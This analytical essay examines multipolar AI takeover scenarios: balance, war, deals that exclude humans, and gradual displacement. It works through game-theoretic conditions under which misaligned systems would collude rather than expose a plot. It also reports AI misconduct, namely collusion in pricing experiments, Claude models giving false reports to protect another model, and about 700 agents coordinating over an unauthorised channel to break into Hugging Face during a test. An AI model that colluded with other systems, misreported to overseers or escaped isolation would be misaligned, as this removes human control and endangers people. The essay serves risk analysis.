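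In their experiments, the teacher and student started as the same model. Birch's system would usually start from a different model than Alder's, so these results don't show that it would inherit a hidden flaw by training on answers from Alder's system. They apply more directly to a firm that builds on weights Alder has released, and to Alder itself if it trains each new version on the previous version's output.

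### Does a short interval make systems more alike?

A follower with too little time to explore its own approach is more likely to steal the leader's weights or train on its answers. If AI does the research, a short final phase also produces many generations of software in a few months, each built by the one before and hardly checked by people. By Hubinger's argument, a flaw in the first generation would tend to persist in later ones.

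Secrecy could have the opposite effect and make the systems less alike. If Alder stops publishing and selling access early in a short interval, Birch has to finish with its own methods. If methods spread widely during a long interval, everyone could end up using the same ones. Hubinger himself thought that slow, continuous progress across many organisations could quite plausibly produce systems that were all alike.

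A longer interval gives developers more time to learn from each other's failures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all five systems share a flaw, and that half the time the flaw appears in a weaker system early enough for developers to fix it. The chance of disaster then falls from 10% to 5%. A single leader would gain as much from the same warning.

The repair also takes time. If Alder's system misbehaves in month 3 of a three-year interval, Birch can change its methods and train again, even if the new run takes three months. If the final phase lasted only three weeks, neither firm could finish such a run, and any flaw that required retraining would still be in both systems at the end.

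## Conflict, bargaining and joint takeover among misaligned systems

If nobody repairs the flaws in time, the world could end up with several superintelligences, most of them misaligned. This might still be better for people than a single misaligned superintelligence. Alder's and Birch's systems may seek the same chips, land and energy, which would make them rivals. What happens to people depends on how the systems handle this rivalry, and there are four broad possibilities.

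| Course | Main conditions | What happens to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance | No system can overpower the rest, and some system gains from having people on its side | They keep some influence |
| War | Attacking pays better than waiting, and the systems can't trust each other's promises | They suffer harm from a fight over something else |
| Deal | The systems can trust each other's promises and divide the gains | They lose control, as they would to a single winner |
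| Displacement | Firms and states that rely on people fall behind those that don't | They lose influence gradually, without an attack |

One course can turn into another. A balance may collapse into a war, for example, and a war may end in a deal.

### A balance of many AIs

A leading system might grow faster than its rivals until it could overwhelm them all. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a larger empire gains more land, science and soldiers and so expands faster. A player who gets ahead of computer-controlled opponents nearly always wins, but human opponents notice and ally against the leader. Millidge expects AIs to ally in the same way, so he thinks several would probably survive unless one gained a decisive advantage early or growth was extremely fast.

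Suppose Alder's system has 40% of the world's power, Birch's has 30%, Cedar's has 25%, and people with weaker AI have the other 5%. Alder's system is stronger than any single rival, but Birch's and Cedar's together outweigh it without people's help. If there were only two systems, with 48% and 47%, people's 5% could decide the outcome, because whichever system they joined would have a majority. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope that people could have influence as small states do is most plausible in a near-tie like this. But the two systems could also join forces, and then people would face 95% of the world's power.

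In a December 2025 talk, Millidge gave another reason for hope. He thinks human kindness and fairness came from competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and that anger at cheats helps sustain cooperation. A society of AIs might develop similar values if its members have roughly equal power, gain from trade and remember how others have behaved. He also thinks they would need some limit on their computing power, because a system that could calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit it would have no use for a rule against betrayal.

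Commenters on the talk doubted that people would benefit from cooperation among AIs. One pointed out that humans cooperate well with each other but have treated other species badly. Another argued that a system that finds friendship useful, but doesn't care about its friend, will stop being a friend when circumstances change. Millidge agreed that cooperation among AIs "doesn't have to involve humans". He suggested making as many systems as possible aligned so they can band together against the rest, but this doesn't help if most systems are already misaligned.

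*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised technology, compares the dangers of one powerful centre with those of many. Many centres could spread dangerous weapons, try to overthrow each other or fail to solve shared problems. One centre could fix its values permanently and attract ruthless people to the top. Fewer outsiders would be checking its AI for deception, and rivals might attack to prevent it from forming. The post argues that many centres deserve more study than they get, but doesn't claim that they would be safer.

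Its most useful proposal for a world of misaligned systems is to build many specialised AI services and give each one only the access its task requires. The proposal is modelled on seL4, the core of an operating system, which lets a program use only the memory it has explicit permission to use. Vehicles and aircraft running seL4 withstood professional hackers in a test by the US defence research agency DARPA. If AI services were as well isolated, a misaligned one could do only limited damage. But the isolation would have to hold against systems that may be much cleverer than the people who designed it.

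The post also describes how personal AIs could find and negotiate deals for their owners, which would make cooperation among people much easier. But if those AIs are misaligned, they might negotiate for their own benefit.

### War between systems

The balance holds only while each system expects an attack to fail or to do it more harm than good. If attacks are quicker than defences, each system has a reason to strike first, which could lead to the long wars that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein fear.

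A system could also attack people because a rival system depends on them, even if it had no other reason to harm people. Millidge considers a leading system that uses a disease to kill or incapacitate the staff of competing AI projects, and thinks it could plausibly prepare this attack in weeks to months. He notes that the defenders would have AI nearly as good as the attacker's, and might find a cure more easily than the attacker could build and deliver the disease in secret.

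Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes a war that nobody intends in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens all-out retaliation if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in the other they report to people who are under public orders to retaliate. Everyone dies in both versions, so having a person make the final decision doesn't help if that person has false information and orders to retaliate.

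The risk of such a war rises with the number of countries that make the same threat. If each country's monitoring system has a 1% chance a year of a false alarm that starts a war, the chance of war within ten years is about 18% with two countries and 40% with five. Critch thinks a slow war would give people more chances to make peace than a sudden one. A slow war could still kill everyone, for example if each side kept building deadlier robots to hunt the other side's citizens.

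Millidge hopes that AIs will be wise enough to avoid wars that leave everybody worse off. He recognises that some might fight anyway, because an AI that wants only paperclips and an AI that wants only staples have much less to trade than two people who each want many things. He also points out that many measures that stop a misaligned system from attacking people would stop an aligned system from disabling its misaligned rivals, so good defences could preserve a dangerous mixture of systems.

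### A deal that leaves people out

Two systems that expect to fight would usually both do better by dividing what they would fight over, as rival states would. The paperclip maker and the staple maker could divide the available metal, or merge. One of Millidge's commenters described how a merger might work. If the staple maker has 1% of the bargaining power, the merged system devotes 99% of its effort to paperclips and 1% to staples, and both may do better than they would alone.

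Critch tells a similar story about three automated organisations that cover the Earth with factories. One is expanding faster than the other two, but to avoid a conflict they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Each then fortifies its own sector in case of a later war. People have no say in the agreement, and the factories eventually use up the resources people need to live.

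In *AI 2027*, the negotiations happen in public. In one ending, the American and Chinese systems are both misaligned, and their governments ask them to help end an arms race. The two systems design a joint successor that is supposed to enforce the peace, but it waits until it controls enough physical power to get rid of people, then gives each of the two systems a share of what it wanted. In the other ending, the American system is aligned and the Chinese one is not. They also make a deal, but the misaligned system settles for a share of distant space and people survive. Because the systems bargain in both endings, the outcome for people depends more on whether any system bargains on their behalf.

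A deal that excludes people has four requirements.

The systems have to communicate. Their developers may try to prevent this, and some readers of *AI 2027* thought the developers would succeed. But companies want AIs that can do business with each other, and governments may want them to negotiate treaties, so people could well build the communication channels themselves. Systems can also coordinate to some extent by watching each other.

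To bargain or take over together, misaligned systems have to trust each other's promises. People rely on reputation and courts, but programs may be able to inspect each other's code. Suppose two programs must choose whether to cooperate, and each would gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. If they can read each other's code, both can follow the rule "cooperate if the other program has the same rule as mine, otherwise betray". Both then cooperate, and neither can gain by changing its rule, because the other would see the change and betray it. The Foresight Institute's post expresses hope that such programs will help people make binding agreements, but misaligned systems could use the same method.

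Nobody can yet read a neural network's intentions from its weights, so Alder's system might inspect the weights of Birch's system and still not know what it intended. It would also have to check that Birch's system really ran on the weights it showed and had no hidden copies. A jointly designed successor, as in *AI 2027*, avoids some of these problems, because each side can inspect the new system as they build it.

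For misaligned systems to reach a bargain, the gains have to be divisible. Land, energy and computing power are easy to share, and *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* suggests dividing the universe in proportion to each system's power on Earth. A goal that only one system can achieve, such as being the sole ruler, cannot be divided.

Finally, each system has to expect more from the deal than from siding with people. Suppose Birch's system can either join Alder's in a takeover or expose the plot. If the takeover succeeds, it should get half of everything, worth 50, and if the takeover fails it gets nothing. People offer it 10 for exposing the plot, and it thinks there is a 90% chance that they will pay. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it will join when:

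chance of success × 50 > 0.9 × 10

The table shows the minimum chance of success at which Birch's system joins. It includes the case where value rises with the square root of resources, so each further gain matters less.

| | Birch's system is sure that Alder's will share | Birch's system thinks there is an even chance of betrayal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value rises in proportion to resources | 18% | 36% |
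| Value rises with the square root | 40% | 80% |

So people don't have to match what the other system offers. They can do nearly as much by making a takeover less likely to succeed, or by giving the plotters reasons to distrust each other. But if Birch's system estimated only a 20% chance that people would keep their word, the threshold in the top left cell would fall from 18% to 4%. People who often deceive AI systems in tests may find it hard to make promises those systems believe.

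Plots are also harder to keep secret when more systems are involved. If each system has an independent 10% chance of exposing the plot, it stays secret 59% of the time with five systems and 12% of the time with twenty. Copies of one model would not decide independently, though, and the Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when copies all make the same mistake, it can look like several checkers agreeing.

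### Displacement without an attack

The first story in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes harm from AI that involves no plot. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly, and these often differ from what people care about. For example, an AI rewarded for reducing reported crime, rather than crime itself, will eventually hide police failures and suppress complaints. Firms in the story likewise make profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

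For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the world grows more complicated, they need AI to do this too, and its success also has to be measured. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, adds that people now usually have to understand a task well before they can hand it to an AI, but AI may take over that work too. People might never all agree that things have gone wrong, because many would be getting richer. A state that stopped the process would fall behind economically and militarily.

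Critch's main story, the "Production Web", develops similarly but ends worse. Competing firms release software that does managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other because they are the quickest to deal with. Eventually companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing can supply each other with everything they need. They also sell people cheap goods, so regulators who look for harm to consumers find none. By the time people realise that the companies don't serve their long-term interests, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies go on to exhaust farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

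He then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the trade and governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster until the others copy them. The story ends the same way each time. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it reaches the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and that person catches up. He therefore thinks that fixing or shutting down a single company would not be enough, and that people would have to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

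Christiano and others disagreed in the discussion under the post. They argued that competition forces companies to produce efficiently but doesn't determine who receives the proceeds. If a company's AI really served its shareholders, it would give them the profits, warn them about the danger, and secure food and water for them as competently as it secured steel. They concluded that the story must include ordinary misalignment somewhere, and that the remedy is to align each system with its owner.

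Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A board that reviews its AI chief executive's decisions loses business to a company whose board doesn't, so it reviews fewer of them, and the company drifts a little further from what the board wanted. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to agree on it. Small imperfections also matter, because if each of a million decisions preserves 99.99% of what people wanted, and the losses multiply, practically nothing is left.

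Much of the disagreement is about how much it would cost to look after people. Suppose two automated economies start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 50% a year, while the other spends a hundredth of its potential investment on people and grows by 49.5%. After ten years, the first is only 3% larger. If looking after people took a fifth of investment, so that the second economy grew by 40%, the first would be twice as large after ten years. The critics think the true cost is close to that in the first example. Critch agrees that it is tiny in the long run, but thinks that ignoring people could give a larger advantage early on, when many companies are growing fast and their boards can't agree to wait.

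A later, admiring reviewer of Critch's post doubted that markets are as efficient as the post assumes. Large companies can survive for years without adopting the most profitable method, and customers may refuse to deal with companies that do. This would slow the process and might give governments time to act.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument beyond companies. States, economies and cultures serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles, a government can ignore its citizens and still collect revenue and win wars. Losing influence in one area also weakens people's influence in others, since companies that no longer need workers can use their money to influence politics and the media. Kulveit and colleagues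 think this could permanently remove people's influence even if AI improves only in small steps and no system ever tries to seize power.

The critics' reply to Critch applies here too. People who still own the machines, and whose AIs are loyal, could use them to defend their position. This reply is strong if most systems are aligned, but in the case considered here most are misaligned, and the AIs advising the owners might be too.

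### When one failure sets off the rest

Christiano's other story begins in the same automated world but ends suddenly. Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these would do well in training because behaving well is a good way to gain influence. They stay useful while people could still recover from a revolt. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack weakens people's ability to respond. A few systems stop cooperating, which worsens the crisis and gives others a reason to stop too. The systems need no prior agreement because each reacts to the same change in its prospects.

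In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter used a model to explain how riots spread, and it also fits this case. Suppose there are ten systems. One will revolt unprompted, another once it sees one other revolt, another once it sees two, and so on up to nine. The first revolt then sets off all the others. But if the system that was waiting for one revolt instead waits for two, the first system revolts, no others follow, and people have to deal with one rogue system instead of ten. Two groups of systems that look almost identical in tests can therefore behave very differently in a crisis.

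If all ten were copies with the same threshold, none would revolt until a shock was large enough, and then they would all revolt at once. Varied systems are more likely to produce small revolts that warn people. But Christiano notes that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to make expensive changes.

### Experiments with today's agents

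In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether language models collude without being told to. Pairs of agents set prices in a simulated market over many rounds, with instructions to make long-run profits. They could see past prices and sales but couldn't send each other messages. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, partly because of a concern, shown in their written plans, about starting a price war. Small changes in the wording of the instructions greatly affected how high the prices went.

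Letting agents talk makes collusion easier. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues (2025) simulated markets in which buyers and sellers continually post offers, with language models as the sellers. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other directly. How much they colluded also depended on the model and on whether they faced oversight or pressure from someone in authority. The 2026 simulations of agents doing business by email, in which every model sent some deceptive or collusive messages, also suggest that communication helps agents collude.

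In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros tested models from rival developers in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. In the usual scoring, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Against an opponent who never forgives a betrayal, cooperating scores at least as well as betraying only if there is at least a 50% chance of another round. Payne and Alloui-Cros set the chance of the game ending after each round at 10%, 25% or 75%, so cooperation made sense in the first two cases but not in the third.

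Google's Gemini models behaved much as this calculation implies they should. They exploited cooperative opponents and mostly stopped cooperating when the game was likely to end soon. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when opponents took advantage of them, and Anthropic's were the quickest to forgive. In nearly 32,000 written explanations, the models discussed how long the game might last and what their opponent was likely to do. So models from different developers can cooperate, but on different terms, and a deal among them could fail if one of them saw a better offer.

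The models were playing for points, and they had certainly met the prisoner's dilemma in training, since it appears so often in books and articles. The results are therefore better evidence of the models' habits than of what systems with large goals of their own would do. Lynch and colleagues' finding that Claude models gave false reports to protect another Claude model's refusal is closer to collusion against people, but those models were acting on values they seemed to share.

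### Seven hundred agents

The largest known case of AI agents working together against their developer's wishes arose during a test of hacking ability, not an experiment on cooperation. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI thought it had isolated from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which investigated and published its findings on 26 August, concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

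The incident shows that agents from a single developer can find a way to communicate, divide up work and act together on a large scale without a person organising them. They didn't need a treaty or a way to verify promises, because they had similar training and faced the same test. The incident also shows that isolation is unreliable if it hasn't been tested against the agents themselves. However, about 500 agents didn't join, so even closely related agents don't always act together.

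The incident doesn't show that Alder's agents would cooperate with Birch's. No rival developer's model took part, and the agents had no conflicting goals to settle or gains to divide. METR's account also suggests that their motive would have ended with the test, unlike a lasting plan to take power. In a joint takeover, rival systems would have to trust partners with different training and perhaps incompatible aims, and no incident so far has tested whether they would.

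People were slow to work out what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the final phase lasted three weeks, a week's delay would use up a third of it.

### Time to adapt and time to agree

Displacement takes years, because companies have to automate and people have to come to depend on them. A three-week final phase is too short for this unless most of it has already happened. Christiano expects that in a fast enough passage, the same failures would occur inside a single AI laboratory instead of across the world. War and secret deals don't need a long interval, since a war requires only weapons and a reason to strike, and a deal requires only systems that can communicate.

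A longer passage to superintelligence would give people more chances to learn. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* points out that researchers in 2015 could hardly have aligned GPT-4 without seeing any of its predecessors, and that later developers did reasonably well by trial and error. If several systems coexist and none dominates, a better one can replace a flawed one. Developers would also have time to build more varied systems, if they chose to, and governments could test isolation measures and set up treaties and emergency procedures.

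Misaligned systems would also gain from a longer passage to superintelligence. They could learn which of the others keep their promises, and people would keep giving them new channels for trade and diplomacy. Millidge worries that a singleton, once formed, would be permanent. If so, a balance among many systems would have to hold every year, since one merger would end it. With a 2% chance of a merger each year, the cumulative chance would pass 50% within 35 years and reach 64% after 50.

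Whether a longer passage to superintelligence helps people or misaligned systems more depends on what keeps the systems from making a deal. If they only need to exchange proposals, they can do that in hours, so stretching the passage from three weeks to three years mainly helps people. If they distrust each other, the extra years could help them as much as they help people. For example, better tools for reading a model's goals from its weights would help people find a misaligned system before it became dangerous, but two misaligned systems could also use those tools to check each other's promises.
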